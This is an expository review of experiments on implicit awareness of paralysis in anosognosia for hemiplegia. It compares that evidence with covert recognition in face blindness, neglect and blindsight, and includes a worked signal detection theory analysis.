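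In *'Moving' a paralysed hand* (2012), Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues tested three paralysed patients with anosognosia, five who were aware of their paralysis, two patients with motor neglect and ten healthy people. The blindfolded participants drew vertical lines with the right hand on a tablet, which recorded how far each line strayed from the vertical. In one condition they drew only the lines. In another they were asked to draw circles with the left hand at the same time, and in a third they only imagined drawing the circles while they drew the lines.

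When asked to draw circles with the left hand while drawing lines with the right, all three patients with anosognosia drew lines that became oval, about as much as those of healthy people. Their left hands never moved, yet they rated the left hand's performance as good or very good. The aware patients and those with motor neglect kept their lines straight. Imagining the circles had no significant effect in any group, so the ovals in the patients with anosognosia seem to come from a real attempt to move the left hand.

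*Temporal coupling due to illusory movements in bimanual actions* (Pia, Spinazzola and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result for the timing of movements. Participants reached for a near, large target or a far, small one. Reaching the far target normally takes longer. But when healthy people reach for both at once, one with each hand, the hand reaching for the near target slows down and the two hands arrive almost together, after 533 and 537 milliseconds in this study.

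The one patient with anosognosia showed the same pattern, although only his right hand moved. It took 1,160 milliseconds to reach the near target when his left hand was supposed to reach for the far one, and 1,109 milliseconds to reach the far target when his left was supposed to reach for the near one. Five patients who were aware of their paralysis showed no such slowing. When Pia and colleagues retested the patient with anosognosia after he had become aware of his paralysis, his pattern of movement times was significantly different.

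These experiments give good evidence that the patients intended to move the paralysed hand and had a working plan for the movement. That counts against the idea that they merely say they moved, without having intended to. It is also consistent with Ramachandran's result, since patients who choose to tie a shoelace apparently mean to use both hands.

It is less clear that the experiments count against implicit awareness. Garbarini and colleagues mention work by Franz and Ramachandran on amputees who vividly feel themselves moving a missing arm. These amputees' good hand shows the same coupling, even though they know the arm is gone. If a person can plan a movement for an arm they know is missing, a patient can plan one for an arm whose paralysis they have registered. The aware stroke patients may have shown no coupling because they had stopped trying to move the arm, in some cases after weeks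 of paralysis.

The choice of patients also limits the result. In everyday two-handed tasks, all three patients in the drawing experiment had acted as if both hands worked, so they had shown no sign of implicit awareness. Garbarini and colleagues suggest looking for coupling in patients who use one-handed strategies. If such a patient's lines also turned into ovals, the same person would be planning a left-hand movement in one task and compensating for its absence in another.

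### Habit, and how far an adapted grip generalises

Patients may also learn a better grip without learning anything about the arm. Someone who has tipped over several trays may start to hold trays nearer the middle. The patients in the 2011 study had had weeks or months to pick up such habits. They also lifted each object four times, so they may have improved during the test, and the researchers' averages would include any such improvement.

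A habit of this kind should be strongest for familiar objects, whereas a patient who has registered that the left arm doesn't move should adapt to any object that needs two hands. By that standard FG is the most convincing case, with grips between 38 and 50 percent on every object. DG is less convincing, with 44 percent on the rod and 8 percent on the tray. Habit doesn't explain GH's grips well, because GH adapted only to the rod and the umbrella, and a patient is more likely to have practised with trays than with long rods. The length of the objects is a better explanation. Measuring only the first lift of a short, unfamiliar object would reduce the influence of both habit and length.

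If FG's grip does reflect the paralysis, then a patient can allow for the paralyzed hand when moving the good one and still describe the lift as two-handed. This would make it easier to reconcile Ramachandran's choice experiment with his view that Mrs. M.'s brain had recorded her paralysis. Patients choose a task based on what they believe about themselves, but where they place a hand on a tray may depend more on what has worked before. No study described here gave the same patients both a choice of prizes and a measured lift, so we don't know whether a patient who grips like FG would also turn down the $5.

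## Experiments on reaction times, emotion and bodily arousal

Patients can learn a better grip through practice and can think about which task to choose, but they have much less control over how long a word holds their attention or how much their skin sweats. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of implicit awareness in response times, emotions and bodily arousal.

### Why a word can slow a response

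The experiments on response times build on the emotional Stroop task, in which participants see one word at a time and name the colour of its letters as fast as they can. Fluent readers can't help taking in the word's meaning, even though the task doesn't require it, and a word that matters to them draws attention away from the colour. Someone who has panic attacks may take longer to name the colour of "suffocate" than of "bookshelf".

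Suppose a patient denies being paralysed but has registered the paralysis. A word like "wheelchair" should hold this patient's attention and delay the response. Because the examiner doesn't ask about the arm, the patient doesn't have to defend the denial or guess what reply is expected.

But slowing can have causes other than implicit awareness. *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, which used the task with words about dementia, lists three possible causes: the word's special relevance to the person, a feeling of threat, and strong emotion. Only personal relevance would point to implicit awareness, and words about paralysis are unpleasant for almost everyone. A good experiment therefore needs equally unpleasant words on other subjects, and a comparison group of patients who know that they are paralysed.

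### Words that slowed one group and sped up the other

Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, measured how strongly words about paralysis captured patients' attention. According to a later review, *Implicit Selective Attention*, the words were distractors shown while the patients responded to something else. When the words were threatening, patients who knew about their paralysis responded faster, while patients with anosognosia responded more slowly. Neutral distractors did not slow the patients with anosognosia, according to the review.

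General slowness or distractibility in the patients with anosognosia would not explain this, since it should also affect their responses to neutral words. But the aware patients had certainly registered their paralysis, and they responded faster to the non-neutral words. Registering a paralysis therefore does not by itself slow people down, and anyone who infers hidden knowledge from slowing has to explain why the same knowledge would have opposite effects in the two groups.

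Nardone and colleagues suggest that the patients with anosognosia had formed new associations with these words since their strokes, and that their slower responses match a pattern that earlier research described as repression. On this view, patients who are aware of their deficits quickly attend to a threat they know about, while patients with anosognosia avoid attending to it because they find it too distressing to acknowledge.

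The study of dementia-related words started from a different expectation, that preserved awareness would make the words more distracting. Activity in the posterior cingulate, a region on the brain's inner surface, differed more between dementia-related and other words in patients with preserved awareness than in patients with anosognosia. So there is no agreed prediction of how awareness should affect such a response. The safest conclusion from the 2007 experiment is that words about paralysis were not neutral for the patients who denied it.

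### Holding back the obvious word

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, added the comparison with other unpleasant subjects. They tested 14 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and a paralysed left side, seven with anosognosia and seven without. The patients had to complete short sentences with an unrelated word. In the standard version of such tests, a patient who hears "London is a very busy" should avoid "city" and might answer "banana". The patient has to hold back the obvious word and find another, which takes longer if something in the sentence distracts them.

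Some sentences were about disability, some were about other unpleasant subjects, and some were neutral. On a separate occasion, the patients rated how relevant the same sentences were to themselves, so the researchers had both implicit and explicit responses to them.

As an invented example, suppose a patient with anosognosia takes 2.0 seconds to respond to neutral sentences, 2.3 to unpleasant sentences unrelated to disability and 2.9 to sentences about disability, while an aware patient takes 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9. The first patient is slower throughout, but this may only reflect a larger stroke. Unpleasantness adds 0.3 seconds for both patients. The subject of disability adds a further 0.6 seconds for the first patient and 0.1 for the second. The effect of interest is the difference between these two increases, 0.5 seconds.

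The actual patients with anosognosia were significantly slower in this sense than the aware patients, although they denied that the disability sentences applied to them. Six of the seven also differed significantly from the aware group when the researchers analysed them individually. In the lifting experiment, only five of 12 patients adapted their grip. The samples are too small to say whether the sentence test is more sensitive or measures something else.

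King's College London's statement about the study, *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), concludes that information about the disability had entered the patients' memories without their awareness. The slowing suggests that the topic had a special significance for them, but it is less clear that this came from registering failed movements.

As with the ratings that Marcel and colleagues collected, the information may instead have come from staff and relatives, whom the patients had contradicted. A sentence about disability might remind patients of the argument and take up their attention, even if they sincerely denied that the sentence applied to them. The aware patients had no argument to remember, which would also explain why the sentences slowed them less. Researchers could test this by adding sentences about something else on which staff keep contradicting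 the patient, such as whether the patient is ready to go home. If those sentences caused the same delay, the delay would be poor evidence of implicit awareness.

The seventh patient with anosognosia did not show the dissociation. This patient's damage was more in the cortex, mostly in frontal areas including the lateral premotor region, but also in the parietal and occipital lobes. The other patients with anosognosia differed from the aware group mainly in damage to the front of the insula, lower motor areas, the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help control movement and learning), the limbic system and deep white matter. Perhaps the seventh patient's stroke had destroyed areas needed to register the paralysis, while the other six had registered it but could not become aware of it. But with only one such patient, fatigue or a lapse of attention could also explain the different result.

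### Negative feelings about other things

In *Implicit awareness of deficit in anosognosia* (2002) and *Negative emotions and anosognosia* (2005), Turnbull and colleagues found that patients who deny their paralysis have an apparently normal range of positive and negative feelings, but tend to direct them at things other than the paralysis. This is evidence against one explanation of why these patients often seem untroubled, which is that damage to the right hemisphere has weakened their negative emotions in general. If that explanation were true, it would also be odd for sentences about disability to disturb them.

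Clinicians have described similar behaviour. Some patients who seem indifferent to a paralysed arm become disproportionately upset about small disappointments. Others became depressed and briefly aware of their paralysis when a psychotherapist talked with them about seemingly unrelated losses. Marcel and colleagues noticed that some patients admitted more about their deficits when the examiner asked in a confiding, emotional tone.

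These observations are evidence against a general loss of negative emotion, but less clearly evidence of hidden knowledge. The patient's distress over a small disappointment may really be distress about the arm, redirected at something else, as Turnbull's emotion-based account of denial holds. But a person who sincerely believes that their arm works has no reason to be upset about it, and may be upset about many other things during a hospital stay. Under both explanations, we would expect patients to show distress about other things but not about the arm.

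### Criticism that made patients more aware

Besharati and colleagues, in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tried to change patients' awareness by changing their mood. The main experiment compared eight patients with anosognosia and eight who knew they were paralysed, one of whom the researchers later excluded as an outlier. The patients first completed sentences with the obvious word, and the examiner praised them with remarks such as "Excellent work". Thirty minutes later, they did a harder version, completing sentences with unrelated words, and the examiner criticised them with remarks such as "You are not doing very well on this task". The remarks roughly matched the patients' performance, but they were chosen in advance and did not reflect the test's norms.

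Before and after each part, the patients answered seven questions about their abilities. Some questions were general, such as whether they had any weakness. For others, the patients had to try something, such as waving the left hand or tying a knot, and then say whether they had done it. Total scores ranged from 0 (full awareness) to 7 (complete unawareness). The researchers used four equivalent versions of the questions to limit learning.

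After the criticism, the scores of patients with anosognosia improved by an average of 2.55 points, compared with 0.75 in the aware group. Praise produced no such improvement. One patient had said beforehand she had no weakness anywhere, and insisted that she had raised her left arm and clapped. Afterwards she said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak". When she tried to tie a knot, she admitted she couldn't.

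The effect was temporary. Scores on a standard awareness scale one to three days later did not differ significantly from those before the experiment. Two other patients with anosognosia, who received the criticism before the praise, improved by 5 and 3.5 points after the criticism, so the order probably does not explain the result.

The comparison with aware patients makes the result look a little stronger than it is, because people who already admit their paralysis have almost no room to improve. The difference between criticism and praise within the anosognosia group avoids this problem, but criticism always went with the hard task and praise with the easy one, whichever came first. The hard task requires patients to suppress the first reply that comes to mind. For someone whose arms have worked for seventy years, "yes, I can move it" may be such a reply, and practice at suppressing replies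 might have helped patients to suppress that one. Besharati and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition with neutral feedback or no feedback. An experiment that used the same hard task with praise, criticism and no comment would show whether the criticism itself made the difference.

Criticised patients might also have become more modest about everything. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with three more patients and also asked them about their drawing, because patients with neglect often leave out the left side of a picture without noticing. Only one of the three had anosognosia for paralysis, and her judgement of her drawing did not change. This is evidence against a general increase in modesty, but it comes from a single patient.

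If the criticism did cause the improvement, the patients may have drawn on an existing record, or they may have taken more notice of new failures, here in waving and tying a knot. The stimulation cases raised the same question. Before the criticism, the patients had denied or overlooked similar failures. So the change seems to be in how they treated the evidence, whether or not any of it was already stored.

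Patients improved less after the criticism if their scans showed damage to the front of the insula, the putamen (part of the basal ganglia) or nearby white matter. Besharati and colleagues suggest that this damage weakens signals about the state of the body and makes old beliefs harder to revise in light of new evidence. They regard the link to particular areas as preliminary because the study had so few patients.

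### Sweating when something painful approaches

Sweating, unlike response times and answers to questions, does not depend on what a patient does deliberately. Researchers have long used the skin conductance response, a brief change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, to look for covert recognition in people with face blindness. Romano, Gandola and colleagues (2014) measured this response in patients with right-hemisphere damage in *Arousal responses to noxious stimuli in somatoparaphrenia and anosognosia*. They moved a painful stimulus towards one hand or the other and recorded the response as it approached.

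The study compared three groups of five patients. The first group had somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one's own limb belongs to someone else. The second accepted the arm as their own but were unaware that it had lost feeling. The third were paralysed but had normal awareness of sensation and no delusion about the arm. In the patients with somatoparaphrenia, the response was significantly smaller when the stimulus approached the affected hand than when it approached the good one. The other two groups showed no such reduction.

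The anosognosia in this experiment was for lost sensation, so the result does not directly bear on patients who deny a paralysis. A normal response also does not show that the patients had implicitly registered the loss, because people who believe that their hand is sound will expect it to hurt and will sweat. Someone who had registered that the hand could not feel might, if anything, sweat less. Paralysis would pose a similar problem, because a painful object approaching the hand alarms both patients who think they can pull it away and patients who know they can't. Romano and colleagues' result is more informative about ownership, since the body reacted less to a threat to an arm that the patient disowned.

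### Skin conductance in patients who deny paralysis

In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Action in Self-Awareness*, D'Imperio tested denial of paralysis itself. The participants were five paralysed patients with anosognosia, five who were aware of their paralysis, and ten healthy people. They looked at pictures of two arms facing each other. The nearer arm appeared from the viewer's perspective, as if it were theirs, and the other held an object.

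In one set of pictures neither the near arm nor the object had moved yet, in another the near arm was reaching for the object, and in a third the object was moving towards the near arm. Half of the objects were dangerous, such as a knife or a shard of glass, and half were harmless but similar in shape, such as a comb or an intact glass. After 4.5 or 5 seconds a yellow or green square covered the picture, and the participant named its colour. Electrodes on the shoulder recorded the skin's response to each picture. In patients, they were placed on the unparalysed side. Patients saw left and right arms on separate days, always starting with the arm on their paralysed side.

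If patients with anosognosia had registered the paralysis, their skin responses to pictures of the affected arm might not match their denials. The two patient groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.07). D'Imperio takes the similar responses as a possible sign of implicit awareness in the patients with anosognosia, but five people per group are far too few to show that the groups respond alike. D'Imperio also standardised each person's responses against their own average and spread, which is sensible when people differ greatly in how much they sweat but removes most of any difference in overall level between the groups.

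The type of picture might still have made a difference. For the paralysed arm, the aware patients responded more to dangerous than to neutral pictures (p = 0.02). The patients with anosognosia did not (p = 0.79), although they responded more when the arm was reaching than when the object was approaching it. These results do not establish that only the aware patients sensed the danger to an arm that could not escape, because the difference between the groups was not significant when they were compared directly (p = 0.06). The aware patients' effect was also tiny, with averages of 0.01 for dangerous pictures and −0.03 for neutral ones on the standardised scale.

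Even healthy people responded more to danger only in pictures where nothing had happened yet, so it is hard to know what response to expect from somebody who has registered their paralysis. D'Imperio notes that the sample was small and concedes that readers may not find the results very strong.

The anosognosia was also mild by one measure. On Bisiach's scale, one of the five patients scored 3, three scored 1.5 and one scored 1, so four fell below the cut-off of 2 that Vocat and colleagues used. However, all five denied motor problems in a second interview.

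Two other results of the thesis are suggestive. The patients with anosognosia named the colours less accurately after pictures of the paralysed arm than after pictures of the good one, while the aware patients did not. D'Imperio compares this to avoiding attention to movements of the left hand. The paralysed side always came first, so practice could have improved accuracy for the good side, but it should then have helped the aware patients too. The patients with anosognosia also rated their ability to handle the objects lower after the task than before it. As with Besharati's patients, an experiment in which nobody told them they were paralysed seems to have made them less confident.

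An earlier study by Hildebrandt and Zieger (1995), which D'Imperio cites, recorded skin and muscle responses during imagined movement of the paralysed limb. These responses fit the evidence from the drawing experiments that patients can still intend to move the arm, and they can be explained without assuming that the brain registers the paralysis. Later studies have not used this method widely. Beccherle and colleagues' 2025 table of assessment tools includes critical feedback and dangerous actions, but no measure of bodily arousal.

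### Repression or a failure to integrate

If the slowed responses come from registering the paralysis, something must still stop patients from reporting it. Advocates of repression think patients shut it out because it is unbearable. Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms (2014), in *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, argue that psychological defence plays a part in at least some patients, and that damage to an emotion-regulation system in the right hemisphere makes them more likely to need it. This would explain why threatening words produce the delay and why the condition usually follows damage to that hemisphere.

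Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, also favours a motivational account, and notes that some of Babinski's patients had for years been very afraid of the impairment they later ignored.

On the other account, information about the paralysis reaches parts of the brain that direct attention and emotion, but the damage prevents it from becoming part of what patients believe about themselves. In a version that Fotopoulou and colleagues proposed in 2010, the insula fails to form a second, more personal representation of the body's signals. This account doesn't require patients to have a motive for denial, and it readily explains the pattern of damage. It is less clear why unintegrated information should slow these patients more than full knowledge slows aware patients. Perhaps a sentence about disability sets off a conflict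 that they can't resolve, whereas an aware patient can recognise the subject and move on.

The effect of criticism does not decide between the repression and integration accounts. An advocate of the repression account could say that criticism broke through the patient's defences, but could equally have explained the opposite result, since a person who feels attacked might deny more. Besharati and colleagues make this objection, and they also doubt that a theory about emotions alone can explain the experiment. The integration account could also fit either result, because it does not predict which events will help the information get through.

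A better test would vary how distressing the unacknowledged fact is. If repression is the cause, sentences about never walking again should produce a longer delay than equally relevant but harmless facts about the affected side, such as an unnoticed new bracelet on the left wrist. If integration is the problem, the harmless facts should cause a delay as well. Both processes might operate in one patient, and distress can also begin after awareness returns. Gainotti describes a man who became aware of his paralysis by watching videos of himself, found this extremely upsetting, and tried to avoid further sessions after several of them. He clearly had a motive for not knowing, but it may not have been what kept him unaware before he saw the videos.

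## Covert knowledge in face blindness, neglect and blindsight

Researchers who looked for implicit awareness of paralysis could draw on earlier work on three other conditions. Some people with face blindness still sweated more when they saw familiar faces. A woman who ignored the left side of space seemed to avoid a house that was on fire on that side. And people with damage to the visual cortex could point to lights they said they couldn't see.

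In these conditions, the unreported information is about something in the world, such as a face or a light, whereas in anosognosia it would be about the patient's own deficit. Patients with face blindness, neglect or blindsight often know very well what is wrong with them. Phillips (2021) reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that GY, the most thoroughly studied person with blindsight, says he has lost all the vision on his right.

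This difference makes the experiments easier to interpret. An experimenter can mix familiar faces with unfamiliar ones, or lights with blank screens, in an order the patient can't predict, and nobody has told the patient the answers. Paralysis can't be varied in this way, since a paralysed arm is paralysed on every trial. But the difference also limits what the experiments can show about anosognosia, because a brain that registers an unrecognised face may still fail to register that an arm hasn't moved.

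### Skin responses to unrecognised faces

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can tell that something is a face but not whose it is, and may rely on voices or clothing to recognise even close relatives. Russell Bauer tested one such patient, LF, in *Autonomic Recognition of Names and Faces in Prosopagnosia* (1984), using a lie-detection method called the guilty knowledge test. In its original form, an examiner reads a suspect several versions of a crime detail while recording skin conductance. Only someone who knows the true version should react to it more than to the others.

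Bauer showed LF photographs of celebrities and relatives. While LF looked at each face, he heard five names, one of them correct. He could not name the faces, and when he had to pick the correct name from the five, he did no better than guessing. But his largest skin conductance response came with the correct name about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without Awareness*, showed two patients pictures of familiar people mixed with pictures of strangers, without names. The patients had larger and more frequent skin responses to the familiar people, although they had no feeling of knowing them. The design is simpler than Bauer's but shows less, because any trace of familiarity could produce this result, whereas LF's responses depended on which name went with which face.

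LF's palms sweated more at the right name than at the wrong ones, but he could not use that response to answer. If he had been able to notice the difference, he could have chosen that name. The experiment therefore shows that the information affected his arousal, but it does not show that he could use it to make decisions.

*Understanding covert recognition*, by Burton, Young and colleagues (1991), discusses further evidence from response times. PH, a patient with face blindness, showed normal priming and interference from faces he could not identify. For example, he took longer to classify a printed name by occupation when it appeared beside the face of someone from a different occupation. The experiment in which sentences about disability slowed patients who denied their paralysis relies on the same kind of interference.

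Not everyone with face blindness shows covert recognition. Avidan and Behrmann report in *Implicit familiarity processing in congenital prosopagnosia* that many people whose face blindness followed brain damage do. The American Academy of Ophthalmology has summarised research that recorded brain activity in people with developmental prosopagnosia, who have never recognised faces well. Famous faces they did not recognise appeared to activate stored visual memories, but did not evoke a later brain response linked to knowledge about the person. Covert recognition may therefore involve remembering a face without knowing whose it is.

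### The burning house

The most cited evidence of unconscious perception in neglect comes from a single patient, PS, whom Marshall and Halligan described in 1988. Phillips (2016) reviews the case in *Consciousness and Criterion*. PS saw pairs of line drawings of a house, one with flames coming out of its left side. She said the houses were the same, and when the researchers asked which she would prefer to live in, she called it a silly question. Made to choose anyway, she picked the house without flames on 9 of 11 trials. When the flames were on the right, she noticed them at once and chose the other house every time.

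Nine out of 11 is not overwhelming evidence, so the result needed replication. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would pick the intact house at least nine times in about 3 percent of such experiments, and would pick either house at least nine times in between 6 and 7 percent.

Attempts to repeat the burning-house experiment gave mixed results. Some of the patients whom Bisiach and Rusconi tested in 1990 consistently preferred to live in the burning house. The left side of the drawing evidently affected their choices, but patients who had registered the fire would be unlikely to choose that house. They may have registered only that one house was lopsided, and the same could be true of PS. Doricchi and Galati (2000) tried to show that a patient had understood the meaning of neglected details, but they acknowledged that a sense of asymmetry, together with what the patient saw on the right,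 could also explain the result.

Visual illusions can test for covert knowledge without requiring researchers to interpret a preference. Vuilleumier and Landis (1998) used four black discs with notches cut out of them, arranged so that people see an illusory white rectangle on top. Three patients with left neglect marked the middle of this figure as they would mark the middle of a real rectangle, which suggests that their brains had processed the notches on the left. But when the patients judged whether two such figures were the same, they were right on all 24 trials with identical figures, all 24 with a difference on the right, and only 4 of 24 with a difference on the left.

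Phillips gives several reasons not to conclude that these patients were unaware of the left side. Patients with neglect have trouble with memory and sustained attention, and comparing two figures takes more of both than finding the middle of one. The figures also differed only in how the discs were filled in, while the illusion depends on the discs' inner edges, which matched. People also tend to answer "same" when they find two things hard to tell apart.

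This tendency affects the burning-house study too. PS could answer "same" whenever she was in doubt, but she had no safe answer when she had to choose a house. She might have been faintly aware of something on the left, enough to sway her choice but not enough for her to call the houses different.

### Seeing without reporting it

Researchers can measure blindsight more precisely, because they can test one patient on hundreds of trials. Blindsight is the set of visual abilities that remain after damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point to the cortex for signals from the eyes. Patients have these abilities in a part of the visual field where they normally say they see nothing.

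Weiskrantz and colleagues published some of the first experiments on blindsight in 1974, with patient DB. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, they asked him to guess where a light had flashed. He was only roughly right when he guessed by moving his eyes, but much more accurate when he pointed, especially if the target was large. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and horizontal from vertical lines, well above chance.

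These abilities are easy to overestimate. In later tests, DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, and he did no better than chance when the shapes he compared were made of lines at the same angles. Weiskrantz concluded that DB could not see form. DB had probably told the X from the O by the direction of their lines.

GY, who has taken part in many more experiments, lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in an accident when he was eight. In a 1997 experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, a black disc flashed during one of two intervals, each 0.6 seconds long, and GY had to say which. When he knew where to expect the disc, he was right on 98 percent of trials at one position and 97 percent at another, but he reported being aware of it on only 65 and 62 percent.

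Some responses in blindsight do not require the patient to guess. *The Neural Basis of the Dynamic Unconscious* (Berlin, 2011) reports that emotional pictures in the blind part of the field can strengthen patients' startle reflex. Like LF's sweating, this shows that information about the picture has reached systems that control the body, but it does not show whether the patient was faintly aware of the picture.

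### Betting on the answer

Bets are another way to measure awareness without asking about it. In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey asked GY to say whether a stimulus had appeared and then to bet a small or a large amount on his answer. His answers were right 70 percent of the time, but he bet optimally on only 48 percent of them. The researchers inferred that he was not aware of the information behind his correct answers.

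However, the optimal policy in this experiment was always to bet high. At even odds, an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right earns an average of 40 pence for every pound staked (0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40). A participant could follow this policy perfectly with no idea which of their answers were right, while one with a fairly good idea might still bet low, because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like winning it.

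Persaud and colleagues reduced this problem in 2011 by comparing GY's good side with his blind side. They weakened the stimuli on his good side until he discriminated equally well on both. He then reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side. Michel and Lau stress in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that he was as willing to bet high on the blind side as on the good side, so a general fear of losing cannot explain the gap in reported awareness.

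Still, on his blind side, GY's bets were less closely related to whether each answer was right than they were on his sighted side. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without knowing which answers were right.

### Weak vision and a strict criterion

The strongest case against unconscious vision is that patients may deny seeing a stimulus because they require strong evidence before saying "yes". When asked "Did you see anything?", they must decide how much evidence is enough. They don't have to decide this when asked "Was it in the first interval or the second?", because they can pick the interval that made the stronger impression. Campion, Latto and Smith argued in 1983 that blindsight might be no more than poor vision combined with a strict criterion. Phillips defends a version of this view, on which the remaining vision is conscious but very different from ordinary sight, with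 no colours, shapes or objects.

Signal detection theory makes the argument precise. It assumes that every trial, with or without a stimulus, produces some amount of evidence in the person's visual system, and that this amount varies randomly. In the simplest version, the amounts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for blank trials and one for trials with a stimulus. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence above which the person says "yes", measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the formulas:

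d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H and F are the proportions of stimuli and blanks, respectively, to which the person says "yes". The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0.

Suppose a patient says "seen" on 16 percent of trials with a light and on 2 percent of blank trials. Then z(0.16) is −0.99 and z(0.02) is −2.05. This gives a d′ of −0.99 + 2.05 = 1.06 and a c of ½(0.99 + 2.05) = 1.52. Someone with no preference for either answer would have a c of 0, so this patient's criterion is very strict.

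Now suppose the same patient has to say which of two intervals contained the light. The evidence from the interval with the light is higher by d′ on average. Because both amounts vary, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The patient picks the right interval whenever the difference is above zero, so

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.75) ≈ 0.77,

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A patient who denies seeing 84 percent of the lights should therefore choose the right interval 77 percent of the time, with no second, unconscious source of vision.

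The percentage of correct answers to the yes/no question obscures this ability. If half of the trials are blank, the patient is right on (16 + 98)/2 = 57 percent overall, not much better than guessing. With a neutral criterion, the same patient would get 70 percent right. Researchers who compare 57 percent on one task with 77 percent on another could easily conclude that the patient has hidden abilities, although d′ is 1.06 in both.

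GY's criterion was even stricter than the one in this example. Azzopardi and Cowey measured it at 1.87 in a yes/no task, and close to 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. With a d′ of 1, someone with a criterion of 1.87 would say "yes" to about 9 percent of stimuli and 1 percent of blanks, but would get 76 percent right in the forced choice.

The three patients with neglect who compared figures answered similarly. They said "different" 17 percent of the time when the figures differed on the left, and never when the figures were identical. The trials were too few to estimate the patients' sensitivity, and same-or-different judgements need a more complicated model. Still, these answers are roughly what we would expect from patients who had some awareness of the left side but said "different" only when they were sure.

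Healthy people can be cautious in the same way. Nartker and colleagues ran five online experiments with 25,000 people in total, who each had one chance to notice something unexpected while busy with another task. In one experiment, a red line appeared to the left or right while people compared the arms of a cross. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6 percent correctly chose the side where the line had been, against 50 percent expected by chance. In another experiment, which included trials without an extra object, the group had a c of 0.45. These are group figures, so some people may have seen the line fairly well without reporting it while others missed it completely.

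### Evidence that the vision is conscious

A strict criterion explains why patients say "no", but it does not establish that they experience anything. Phillips's evidence that they do is that patients report more experience when researchers word the question differently. In a 2001 study, Stoerig and Barth told GY to press a button when he saw something, and he hardly ever pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they told him to press it if he was "aware of" something, he responded to the same lights across large parts of that field.

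Offering more possible answers can have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a patient, GR, who seemed to have typical blindsight when she had only two possible answers. When she rated her experience on a four-point scale from none to clear, she scored above chance only when she reported at least a vague experience. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, compared a two-answer measure with a longer scale in another patient, SL. When she could answer only "seen" or "guessed", she answered "guessed" on some trials where she would have reported a weak experience on the longer scale.

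GY's own descriptions also suggest some experience. He has compared moving stimuli to a black shadow on a black background, and to "a mouse under a blanket". He once said that his awareness score for faint stimuli should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips infers from this that GY's zero already includes some dim awareness, because nobody can be less aware than completely unaware.

Michel and Lau reply that a vague sense that something has happened cannot explain how a patient knows what it was. They note that SL reported awareness on more than half of the trials, even though she performed at chance in four of the five tasks. Her awareness was therefore often unrelated to the features she was trying to tell apart. It could have come from something indirect, such as noticing that her eyes had moved. They add that DB sometimes did better under conditions that removed whatever experience he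 reported.

Phillips also has to explain why GY did the opposite of what he was told in a 2008 experiment by Persaud and Cowey. They asked him to choose the quadrant where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. When the pattern was in his blind field and had high contrast, he chose its actual location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when he was trying to find it (64 percent). Persaud and Cowey concluded that he was not conscious of the pattern's location, since he would otherwise have used that information to avoid it.

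Phillips suggests that GY picked the location with the stronger impression unless he was sure that he saw the pattern, in which case he switched. If his criterion for being sure was very strict, he would almost never switch, which reproduces the result. But this is a strange strategy, because someone who has to avoid the pattern and has a faint impression of it in one place should choose the other place, however unsure they are.

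### Does the arithmetic fit?

The formula for forced choice can be used to test the criterion account. If the two tasks use the same information, d′ from yes/no answers should predict accuracy in the forced choice, however strict the criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey found that the prediction held for moving stimuli in GY's blind field, but that for stationary ones he did better in the forced choice than his yes/no answers predicted. In the worked example, an equivalent difference would mean that the patient chose the right interval 86 percent of the time instead of 77.

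Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same kind of gap in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. There was no gap for barely visible stimuli on their unaffected side. A strict but stable criterion cannot cause the gap, because d′ already accounts for the criterion's strictness.

A criterion that changes from trial to trial could make the d′ calculated from yes/no answers too low, because the changes add noise to those answers. They don't affect a comparison between two intervals. If the true d′ is 1.5 and the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1, the d′ calculated from yes/no answers is 1.5/√(1 + 1²), or 1.06, but accuracy in the forced choice is still Φ(1.5/√2), or 86 percent. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed this explanation, and they found that GY's answers depended on his previous answers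 in a way that fits it.

To explain why GY's criterion would be unstable only for stationary stimuli, Phillips suggests that people need a stock of past experience to keep a criterion stable, and that GY makes little use of his blind field in daily life. Michel and Lau object that this should affect moving stimuli as well, unless he uses his blind field to see movement, and they know of no evidence that he does. They propose instead that he has nothing to anchor his criterion to because he does not consciously see the stationary stimuli.

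They also argue that a criterion is not always part of the decision about what to say. There may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which a person experiences nothing. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but this does not make people see faint elephants. In one experiment, researchers altered the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, which shifted their criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. This suggests that some shifts arise in perception itself. A c of 1.52 could then describe either a patient who is reluctant to say "seen" or one who usually has no experience to report.

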